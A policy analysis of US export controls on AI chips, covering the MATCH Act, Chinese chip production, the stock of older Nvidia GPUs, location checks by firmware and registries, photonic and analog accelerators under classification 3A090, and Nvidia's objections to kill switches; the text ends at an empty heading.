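Supporters argue that the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to develop its own AI chips, but a ban on sales alone would take years to have much effect. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

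A ban on servicing would work sooner. IO+ estimates that yields would deteriorate after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, so a ban that began in August 2027 would start to reduce output between August 2028 and February 2029. If SMIC's yield fell from 40% to 30%, each wafer would produce 21 Ascend 950s instead of 28. SMIC could make up for this by using more wafers, at a higher cost. CXMT is less able to do so because its HBM is already the bottleneck, so lower yields there would probably reduce AI chip output more.

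ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. ASML has a lot to lose from them. It expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut its revenue by 14 to 15%. But others make the same argument, including a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times. The specialist expects that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

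Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Existing export controls and Chinese industrial policy probably contributed to this, so the MATCH Act would speed up an existing trend. One toolmaker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, claims its lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers. But these are dry machines, and SMIC's advanced processes depend on immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

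The House version of the MATCH Act also tries to slow China's toolmakers by treating their factories like those of advanced chipmakers, which would cut them off from American and allied parts. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The Act could therefore both hold down Chinese chip output in the late 2020s and leave China with stronger toolmakers in the 2030s, by which time the House version would be close to expiring.

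The plan also depends on allies who object to it. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill, and the European Commission wants Congress to drop it. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, argues that the president can get more by bargaining. It cites an extreme-ultraviolet machine that never reached a Chinese customer after American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The bill could also affect chip buyers outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more.

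The MATCH Act would usefully complement the Chip Security Act, because a location check on Nvidia's chips is more effective if buyers have fewer Chinese chips to switch to.

### Sales outside China

Commerce's November licensing rule gives some foreign buyers more reason to consider Chinese chips. *GT Voice*, an opinion column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that tighter US controls could create opportunities for Chinese chipmakers in Asia. This is a prediction rather than a report of sales.

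There is little evidence of Chinese AI chip exports. The IDC and TrendForce figures cover only the Chinese market, and Epoch AI's model does not separate exports from domestic sales. The clearest foreign business so far is Huawei renting Ascend 950s to overseas customers, which it can do without moving any chips out of China.

Chinese companies already can't get enough domestic AI chips, and large exports would reduce that supply further. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would get 88,000 H100 equivalents, or about 0.4% of Nvidia's output that year. That is too few to replace Nvidia's chips in the cloud industries of even a few countries.

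China's limited output could still be plenty for one determined buyer. China Telecom pre-trained its Xing4 model on 8,192 910Cs, about 0.7% of Huawei's computing output for 2026. Huawei, or the Chinese government, could spare that many for a favoured foreign customer without much effect on supply at home. The shortage therefore does more to prevent a general move to Chinese chips than to stop a single foreign developer from using them to avoid oversight.

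## Older and lower-performance GPUs

Huawei's output is small compared with the number of GPUs Nvidia has already sold. The Chip Security Act would not apply to those GPUs if they stay with their current owners, or to new ones below its thresholds. In theory, the older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally could train a model as large as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. But there would be far too few of them for a frontier training run in 2027 if training runs keep growing at their recent pace.

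### How many chips Nvidia has already sold

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales of each chip from early 2022 to October 2025. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market under successive export rules.

| Chip | Chips sold | H100 equivalents | Above the 3A090 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 900,000 | 280,000 | Yes |
| A800 | 120,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
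| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | Yes |
| H800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | Yes |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 220,000 | No |
| **All older models** | **6.9 million** | **5.0 million** | |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | Yes |

These are sales figures, so they include chips that have since failed. They leave out A100s sold before 2022. The number of A100s sold since then could be between 0.7 and 1.2 million.

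In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The older models made up at most a third of that. Nvidia is expected to produce another 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which would cut the older models' share to 13% or less by the end of the year. So most of the computing power without a mandated mechanism is in recent chips, and the Act's one-year deadline would let Nvidia ship many more of them before the mechanism is required.

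The location of these GPUs matters as much as their age. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The other 18% is in the countries where the Act would affect lawful buyers. If A100s, H100s and H200s are distributed in the same proportions, those countries have the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s in these three models.

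China's lawful stock is easier to estimate because Chinese companies bought nearly all of the A800s, H800s and H20s. Together these amount to about 380,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese totals. If smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, and most were at least as fast as an H100, the smuggled chips added more computing power than the three lawful models combined.

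Gaming cards are harder to count because most never run an AI model. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does slightly more arithmetic than an A100, but it has only 24 GB of memory and no fast direct link to other cards, so it suits small models and experiments.

### How fast the stock shrinks

Few chips seem to wear out quickly. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of error records from a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, mostly A100s and related A40s. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. Memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. Operators could clear many faults by resetting the GPU or restarting the server.

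The study measured errors and downtime rather than chip lifetimes, so any rate of permanent loss is an assumption. If 5% of the older chips failed permanently each year, their total would fall from 5.0 million H100 equivalents to 4.3 million after three years. At 10% a year, it would fall to 3.6 million.

Owners have little reason to retire a chip early to save electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to *Is Compute the New Oil?*, a newsletter by the commentator Westenberg, Amazon raised its price for a reserved H100-hour from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. Even if the market price were half that, switching off a working H100 to save power would make no sense. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*,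 found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which would help explain why old chips are getting more expensive.

Operators have more reason to replace old chips where a site cannot get more power. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system can serve up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200. An operator with a fixed power supply could therefore earn far more by replacing its old chips, and would probably sell them. If it sold them abroad after the rule came into force, the buyer would need a governance mechanism on any chip above the thresholds.

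Old chips also become less competitive as new ones improve. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the world's stock of AI chips in mid-2025 and mid-2026. Its capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, but its peak speed with 8-bit numbers grew by a factor of only 2.6. Agents process long texts, so their speed depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300 is worth eight H200s by Li's measure, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of one H200. The measure is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

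### Training Grok 4 on old chips

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. The number of chips needed for a run is

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds).

In a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) at an average of 35% of peak 16-bit speed, an A100 would complete about 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations and an H100 about 3.0 × 10²¹.

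| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 |
| Chips needed | 530,000 | 167,000 |
| Share of the number sold since early 2022 | 59% | 4% |
| Power for the chips alone | 212 MW | 117 MW |
| Power for the whole data centre | about 420 MW | about 230 MW |
| Price of the chips when new | $6.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

The A100 run is close to impossible because it would need more than half of all the A100s sold in those years, and no buyer could gather that many. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts only 41,208 A100s in all the clusters it tracks. The H100 run is expensive but realistic. China's A800s, H800s and H20s could also provide enough compute if a developer pooled 44% of them. These chips are already in China, so no American export rule can add a location check to them.

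However, these stocks quickly fall behind the needs of frontier training. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for two years after Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2027 would take 25 times as many operations as Grok 4 did. It would need 4.2 million H100s for 100 days, almost as many chips as all the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

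The formula treats half a million chips as one very fast chip, but 530,000 A100s would fill more than 66,000 eight-chip servers. Data moves more slowly between servers than within them, so utilisation would probably fall below 35%. At 20% utilisation, the run would need about 930,000 A100s, more than the estimated number sold since early 2022. Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links than the A100 and H100 to satisfy the export rules of the time, so a pooled Chinese cluster would have the same problem.

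Total memory would be less of a constraint. By the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights would fill only 320 H100s with 80 GB each. But chips with less memory would require splitting the weights across more chips, which increases the traffic between them.

Failures would be harder to manage. In the Illinois system, an error on the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours, and two-thirds of these errors ended the user's job. If errors rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 530,000 would have one about every minute. A well-run training cluster might have far fewer errors than a university machine, but its software would still have to work around faults almost continuously. Cui and colleagues project that large systems need 5–20% more GPUs than the job requires, which would add 27,000 to 106,000 A100s.

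The comparison also somewhat understates the H100's advantage, because the A100 has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. If a developer used this format on H100s and got the 1.46-fold speed-up that SemiAnalysis measured, about 115,000 H100s would be enough.

### Whether better algorithms keep old chips useful

More efficient training methods often work on old chips as well as new ones. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match Grok 4 with about 59,000 A100s or 19,000 H100s, many of which would still be running.

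How much older chips matter depends on what a government wants to prevent. If it wants to keep rivals behind the frontier, old chips become less of a problem each year, because laboratories with Blackwell or Rubin chips can use the same methods with far more computing power. But if it wants to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, old chips become more of a problem as reproducing that ability takes less computing power.

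Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of this decline comes from cheaper and faster hardware, so an A100 owner doesn't get the full benefit. Old chips remain suitable for fine-tuning, running small models and producing training data overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer. They are much less suitable for serving agents that read long documents, or for methods that depend on 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips do not support.

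### Adding a location check by firmware

The Hopper generation is the best candidate for an update, and it makes up most of the older stock. The H100 already has the necessary keys, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on it. Intel also lists the H100 and the Blackwell B200 as supported by its service for checking attestations. The lack of Hopper attestation in Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool therefore looks like a product decision rather than a hardware limit.

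An owner could try to remove an unwelcome update by reinstalling older firmware. Nvidia already discourages this on some Hopper servers. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use Nvidia's security features that the company does not support going back from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. A location check delivered in a one-way update like this would be harder to remove, though a skilled owner might still find a way.

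The A100 may be able to prove its identity, but no product yet offers this to ordinary customers. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a technical guide to attestation reports, describes a check that accepts chips from either the Hopper generation or the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Nvidia was also exploring support for both generations when it was developing its location feature, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But neither Fleet Intelligence nor Intel's service lists the A100. None of these lists includes gaming cards.

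| Chips | Prospects for a location check by update |
|---|---|
| B200, B300 | Nvidia's tool already offers attestation |
| H100, H200 | Demonstrated on the H100, but not offered in Nvidia's tool |
| H800, H20 | Probably feasible, since they are Hopper chips, but most owners are in China |
| A100, A800 | Uncertain |
| Gaming cards | No sign of support |

Even a technically simple update needs the owner's cooperation. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free, but customers who install it can presumably remove it. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a little over 1% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by October 2025. Nvidia could increase the share by refusing to sell new chips to operators that do not install it on their old ones. This would work on a Malaysian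 cloud company that wants Rubin chips, but not on a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia anyway.

### Registries and lower thresholds

A ping gives a chip's location, but an official also needs to know where the chip should be. IAPS therefore suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips. Commerce could start a registry for chips already abroad with the record of users that the June amendment would allow. IAPS estimates that a software-only system for checking locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, although a worldwide network of landmarks would cost more.

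Most of the registry would be easy to fill because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even without a registry, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had located an estimated 44% of it at 86 sites by September 2026. But large American companies are the owners least likely to divert chips. The registry matters more for smaller owners, and Nvidia's sales records may not identify them because its immediate customer is often a server manufacturer. Officials would have to trace each batch through distributors and resellers, or ask owners to declare their chips.

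The registry could help even though smugglers would not declare their chips honestly, because it would make undeclared chips suspicious. If lawful owners had to register their H100s, a reseller offering a thousand unregistered ones would have to explain where they came from.

Lowering the export thresholds would have less effect on chips already installed. A small reduction would bring the H20 under 3A090, but nearly all H20s are already in China. No reduction would cover the RTX 4090, because the Act excludes gaming cards regardless of speed. Congress would have to change the definition to include it.

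A threshold for a whole data centre would deal with old chips more directly. If a rule required operators to register any site above 12 million TPP, the limit that Commerce uses for remote access, about 2,400 A100s would trigger it. Officials could check such a site through inspections and power records even if none of its chips could respond to a ping. An operator could stay below the limit by splitting its chips among smaller sites, but the slower links between sites would make the chips much less useful for a large training run.

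## Light-based and analog accelerators

The accelerators described so far all calculate digitally, by switching transistors on and off. Several startups and university laboratories are building chips that calculate with light or varying electric currents instead. These might appeal to a buyer looking for a chip that the Chip Security Act doesn't cover, because the export classification the Act relies on refers to "digital processing units". But no light-based or analog chip was known to have trained a large language model by December 2026, and the designs closest to market work alongside GPUs.

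### Multiplying with light and with current

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying a matrix (a grid of weights) by a vector (a list of inputs). Each output is a sum of products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A light-based chip, also called a photonic chip, can get this sum from the way light behaves:

1. A laser supplies a beam for each input, and a modulator, which works like a very fast dimmer, sets the beam's brightness to match the input.
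2. Each beam passes through an element that transmits a fraction of the light. That fraction is the weight.
3. A detector collects the beams and turns their total brightness into an electric current, which represents the output.

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the detector receives (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50. Designers can handle negative weights by subtracting one detector's reading from another's. Some chips use a mesh of interferometers, which split and recombine beams of light. The alignment of the beams' waves determines how much light leaves by each path. Neurophos, a startup in Austin, Texas, instead uses a grid of about 1,000 by 1,000 microscopic modulators, according to Jacobs in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*.

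An analog in-memory chip stores each weight in a memory cell as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on the same wire add up. If two cells have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens and receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the wire carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamps. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from elsewhere, which saves much of the time and energy a GPU spends moving data.

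### The cost of converting signals

The rest of the computer is still digital, so the chip has to convert every input to an analog signal and every output back. *Green Light* (2026), a simulation of light-based accelerators for small devices, lists 1.1 milliwatts for a detector, compared with 30 for a fast output converter and 50 for an input converter. The output converter takes 10 billion samples a second, so each conversion uses about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

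A large grid spreads this cost over more arithmetic. To multiply one vector by an N-by-N grid, a chip converts N inputs and N outputs and performs about 2N² operations. If each conversion takes energy E, the conversion energy per operation is

2NE ÷ 2N² = E ÷ N.

Light-based chips become less energy-efficient at higher precision because their converters use more power. *SKYLIGHT* (2026), a modelled design for such a chip, assumes that a converter's power is proportional to 2ᵇ ÷ (b + 1), where b is the number of bits. Going from 4 to 8 bits therefore multiplies the converter's energy use by about nine, and going from 4 to 16 bits by about 1,200. The table applies this rule to a 4-bit converter that uses 3 picojoules.

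| Precision | Energy per conversion | Per operation, 64 × 64 grid | Per operation, 1,000 × 1,000 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 3 pJ | 0.05 pJ | 0.003 pJ |
| 8 bits | 27 pJ | 0.4 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| 16 bits | 3,600 pJ | 56 pJ | 3.6 pJ |

An entire H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at peak speed. The light-based chip could use much less energy per operation at 4 bits, but at 16 bits its converters alone would use more than the H100, even with the larger grid. Designers can avoid 16-bit converters by splitting numbers into pieces or giving a group of numbers a common scale, but these methods add steps or lose some accuracy.

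Noise also limits precision. Light arrives as individual photons, so its measured brightness fluctuates slightly. Each additional bit of precision needs about four times as much light, because the fluctuation relative to total brightness shrinks only with the square root of the number of photons. Heat and small manufacturing differences add more errors.

*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) finds that converters dominate the power use of many analog electronic chips, but that light-based designs can do enough operations at once to keep their energy efficiency competitive.

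### Memory traffic and changing weights

A chip with a million weights in its grid can hold only a tiny part of a large model, so it must keep loading new ones. Suppose that loading a weight also costs E, and that the chip uses each set of weights for B input vectors before replacing it. The energy per operation becomes

E ÷ N + E ÷ 2B.

At 4 bits, with a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, this is 1.5 picojoules if B is 1 and 0.0045 picojoules if B is 1,000. This is consistent with the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that running AI models on optical hardware saves energy mainly when the models and batches are large.

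A light-based chip still has to load a model's weights from memory. Neurophos plans to put 768 GB of high-bandwidth memory on its first product, the Tulkas T100, more than five times as much as a Huawei Ascend 950DT has. A Chinese version of such a chip would therefore need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which already limits Huawei's output. Memory bandwidth also limits text generation, so faster multiplication helps mainly with processing prompts (prefill), which is Neurophos's first target.

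Training adds three difficulties:

- The weights change after every step. *SKYLIGHT* stores them in a material that holds its state without power, so the chip spends energy on them only when it rewrites them. That suits a finished model much better than one in training.
- The changes are small. If a weight can take 256 values between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, and a change of 0.0001 disappears in rounding. The usual remedy is to keep a more precise digital copy of the weights, but the chip must then reload from that copy.
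- Running inputs through the model takes only about two of the six operations that training needs per weight and token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weights, and some of them multiply two sets of numbers that both change constantly. If a light-based chip did the first two operations for free and GPUs did the rest, the arithmetic left for the GPUs would fall by only a third.

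### Optical links for GPUs

Many companies described as photonic AI startups sell optical links, which carry data between digital chips, rather than light-based computing. Lightmatter, one of the best-known, was worth $4.4 billion in October 2025. It has developed a light-based processor, but its *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents this as research and says the company is "fully committed" to connecting chips. Lightmatter's Passage M1000 can carry 114 terabits a second. Ayar Labs, backed by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, also concentrates on links.

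Celestial AI's product combines an optical switch with up to 32 TB of memory that several accelerators can share. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (Ding and Diep, 2025), written by two of the company's engineers, evaluates the product without significantly changing the GPU's core design. PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, has also moved into optical switches. Its laboratory prototype has eight ports, compared with 136 on the mirror-based switches that Google uses, according to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026).

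A data centre that buys optical links still needs accelerators, and a rule that covers those accelerators still applies. Investment in companies that sell optical links is therefore poor evidence that buyers will soon have an alternative to GPUs.

### What the computing chips have done

Lightmatter's research processor is probably the best-documented light-based chip. Its engineers reported in *Nature* in April 2025 that it had run an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format with shared scales, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at 16 bits. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take 15 of these processors.

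IBM has measured better efficiency on an analog in-memory chip, but on a narrower task. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that five chips had transcribed speech with a network of 45 million weights. A chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 2.8 trillion for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. The researchers had trained the network elsewhere and written its weights into the chips. At nine million weights per chip, storing a model with 1.6 trillion weights would take about 178,000 chips.

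Digital chips can also save energy. According to the 2026 survey, NorthPole, an IBM chip that places digital circuits next to memory, achieves up to five times the H100's energy efficiency on vision tasks. The owner of such a chip could not argue that it lacks digital processing units.

The German company Q.ANT has gone further towards selling a light-based processor. It delivered a system to a supercomputing centre near Munich in 2025 and unveiled a new chip, the NPU Gen 2+, at a Chicago conference in November 2026. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* describes a large language model that uses the chip for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ* reports that an AMD GPU worked alongside the chip in the demonstration. Q.ANT intends the chip as a co-processor and plans commercial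 systems for the second half of 2027. Independent tests have not yet confirmed the chip's speed and power use.

Neurophos makes the boldest claim, projecting that its T100, which does not exist yet, will perform 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second at 1 to 2 kilowatts, or about 35 times the B300's 4-bit speed. By the usual count, a 1,000-by-1,000 grid running at the planned 56 gigahertz would perform 112,000 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of that total, so the projection must include some other source of parallelism. Jacobs notes that most of the chip's energy would go into converting between light and electricity.

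TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* reports that Neurophos was still testing a proof-of-concept chip. The company does not expect full production before mid-2028, and its first shipments would number in the thousands. ServerNews' *ИИ-расчёты — в OPU* puts Neurophos's total funding at $118 million.

Chinese laboratories are active in both fields:

- Researchers at Tsinghua University reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had trained optical networks on the optical hardware itself. The networks handled tasks such as image classification and were far smaller than a large language model.
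- Lightelligence, which began at MIT and is now based in Shanghai, reported a 64-by-64 light-based multiplier in *Nature* in 2025. The company demonstrated it on optimisation problems.
- A Peking University group reported in *Nature Electronics* in 2025 that its analog memory chips had solved matrix equations to 24-bit precision by repeatedly correcting a rough answer. The matrices measured only 16 by 16.

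The Peking University result shows that analog hardware can be precise if a problem allows repeated correction, but not that the same method would work economically on billions of changing weights.

These results can't be used to estimate the cost ratio k, because nobody has completed a large training job on such chips or published what one would cost. The pairing with GPUs also weakens the case that buyers could use these chips to avoid governance mechanisms. Neurophos envisages connecting a rack of 256 T100s to a rack of Nvidia GPUs, and Q.ANT's demonstration needed an AMD GPU. A foreign buyer who built such a system with new GPUs would still own covered chips.

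### Whether 3A090 reaches them

The first version of export classification 3A090, from October 2022, clearly included light-based and analog chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, reprints the text in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (January 2023). One item covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, and a technical note named units that use photonics, memristors (a type of analog memory cell) or analog weights. Since an analog signal has no bit length, the rule multiplied a chip's analog operations per second by 8. A chip met the performance test at 600 trillion analog operations a second (600 × 8 = 4,800), but the rule covered it only if it also had fast connections to other chips.

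A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) removed that item. The rule instead covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that meet the performance thresholds. Exporters had complained that they could not tell how to count operations, and the bureau said it wanted to simplify the calculation. Its explanation does not mention analog or light-based chips, so the bureau may have dropped them by accident.

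A chip with no digital processing unit seems to fall outside the new wording. Practical accelerators are rarely so pure, however. The T100 would surround its optical grid with digital memory and vector units, and lawyers could read the rule in two ways:

- An exporter could argue that only the digital units count towards the threshold. The optical grid would then add nothing to the chip's TPP.
- Commerce could argue that one digital unit brings the whole chip under the rule. The technical notes support this reading, because they add up performance over "all processing units" on the chip, and a separate note still lists in-memory processors as an example.

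Commerce's reading seems slightly stronger for a mixed chip, but a company with a lot to lose could reasonably ask for a ruling.

The table shows what would happen if the optical units did count. For the current formula, it uses the bit length each company gives for its chip.

| | Trillion operations a second | 2022 formula | Current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's research processor | 65.5 | 524 | 1,048 |
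| Neurophos T100 (projected) | 470,000 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Main threshold | | 4,800 | 4,800 |

Both counting formulas give the same result for these chips. Lightmatter's processor falls below the threshold, and the T100 would exceed it by a factor of several hundred. The rule uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a startup could bring its chip under control by claiming a high enough speed in sales material for investors.

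The operations in a Fourier transform are harder to count. The formula assumes that a chip multiplies and adds, whereas Q.ANT's chip gets the transform from the physical behaviour of light. Calculating a 1,024-point transform directly takes about a million multiplications, but a standard shortcut needs only about 5,000. The chip's official speed could differ by a factor of about 200 depending on which method Commerce treats as equivalent.

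Other classifications might fill part of the gap. Entry 4A004 covers optical and neural computers, and 3A001 includes some fast modulators for analog signals. Both have ".z" codes, which the Chip Security Act's definition includes, but these codes depend on the 3A090 or 4A090 performance levels, so their coverage again depends on whether analog operations count. A catch-all entry, 3A991.p, applies from 8 trillion operations a second, but it carries much lighter controls and is not among the codes the Act mainly relies on.

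Commerce has amended 3A090 since 2023, including in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), but in June 2026 it still defined advanced computing items by 3A090, 4A090 and the related codes (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements*, 2026). The Act could cover more than the classification does, because an optical accelerator that did a GPU's job might well fit the June amendment's clause on functionally equivalent items.

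### Chips from older factories

Light-based chips gain little from the newest manufacturing processes. The light they use has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, so the channels that guide it are hundreds of nanometres wide, and a 3-nanometre process would not make them much smaller. According to ServerNews, Neurophos's chief executive told The Register that the company's first test chip was made with a standard manufacturing process. The Peking University group used a 40-nanometre process for its analog memory.

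Chinese foundries can make these circuits without the scarce machines that SMIC needs for Ascend chips. Foundry rules that apply only to advanced nodes might not cover the circuits. But the advantage is smaller for a complete accelerator, because the digital circuits that feed the optical grid still benefit from advanced transistors, and a large model still needs HBM.

Older nodes also affect the performance-density test, because the rule counts only the area of logic made with non-planar transistors. Foundries generally use these three-dimensional transistors at 16 nanometres and below. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that an exporter leaves out the area of any planar part, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* also exclude high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

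Leaving planar dies out of the area calculation can work for or against the exporter. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 2,000, a modern digital die of 400 square millimetres and an optical die of 600 square millimetres made on an older, planar process. Only the digital die counts, so the official density is 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5, high enough to bring the chip under 3A090. If the optical die also counted, the density would be 2 and the chip would fall outside 3A090. But if every part of the chip used planar transistors, the official area would be zero and the density could not be calculated, so only the main TPP threshold of 4,800 would clearly apply.

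### The case for early rules

Commerce could restore the analog wording now with little effort by reusing its 2022 text. The performance threshold would exclude small research chips such as Lightmatter's. If Commerce waits, foreign buyers could build up another stock of uncovered chips, as happened with older GPUs. If Neurophos shipped 5,000 T100s that performed as projected, their combined 4-bit speed would equal that of about 174,000 B300s.

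These chips could physically carry a location check, because the digital circuits that connect an optical grid to its server could hold a private key and sign a ping just as a GPU does.

One argument for waiting is that peak speed is a poor measure of what these chips can do. A T100 that could only process prompts, and only at 4-bit precision, would be useless for most of a training run, yet its TPP would equal that of about 119 H100s. Seven of them would exceed the 12 million TPP limit in the remote-access rule. Startups would also bear compliance costs before they had much revenue, and the rules would still not cover Chinese versions sold in China.

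On balance, Commerce should correct the definition soon but wait to set detailed technical requirements until there is a product to apply them to. Under the June amendment, it could let a startup begin with audits. The case for stricter rules would be much stronger if an optical or analog system completed every stage of training on a model with billions of weights and measurements showed that it used less total power than GPUs doing the same job.

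## Nvidia's objections and the reaction of foreign buyers

Nvidia argues that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips if someone else can control or monitor the chips. In the switching condition, distrust raises R, the loss a buyer expects from being watched or cut off, so it could cause substitution even if the mechanism cost nothing. But Nvidia's strongest objections concern remote shutdown, which the Chip Security Act would not require. In November 2026, the company also decided to require some of its foreign customers to use location software. Its lost sales in China seem to result more from export controls and Beijing's support for domestic chips than from fear of tracking.

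### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's fullest public statement on the subject is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber's main concern is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. A kill switch lets the attacker bypass all of them. If every chip obeys a shutdown order signed with the same key, anyone who steals the key can disable every chip at once. If the switch is built into the circuits, the manufacturer cannot remove it with an update, so the weakness lasts as long as the chip does.

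Reber adds that a kill switch would reverse normal practice. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, companies and governments rushed to fix them, and he sees no sense in making chip designers add a new flaw on purpose. He also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, as proof that such functions destroy users' confidence.

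At the k of 2.4 estimated for Huawei's Ascend chips, the buyer in the earlier $1 billion example would switch to them only if it put the chance of losing its $3 billion model to a kill switch at about 50% or more. But a government that runs its hospitals and tax office on chips with a kill switch might put the damage from a shutdown at $30 billion, and a 5% chance would then be enough to make it switch. So Reber's argument matters most for buyers who run essential services.

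Supporters of the Chip Security Act largely accept the argument against kill switches, and CAIS Action Fund says it doesn't want them either. The argument doesn't apply to a ping, which only requires the chip to sign a number. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could collect the chips' rough locations or send false reports about them, but the chips would keep running. The Act would also leave out many of the machines that Reber lists as using Nvidia's GPUs, such as MRI scanners, self-driving cars and game consoles, because the June 2026 amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centres.

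### Whether location checks would lead to remote control

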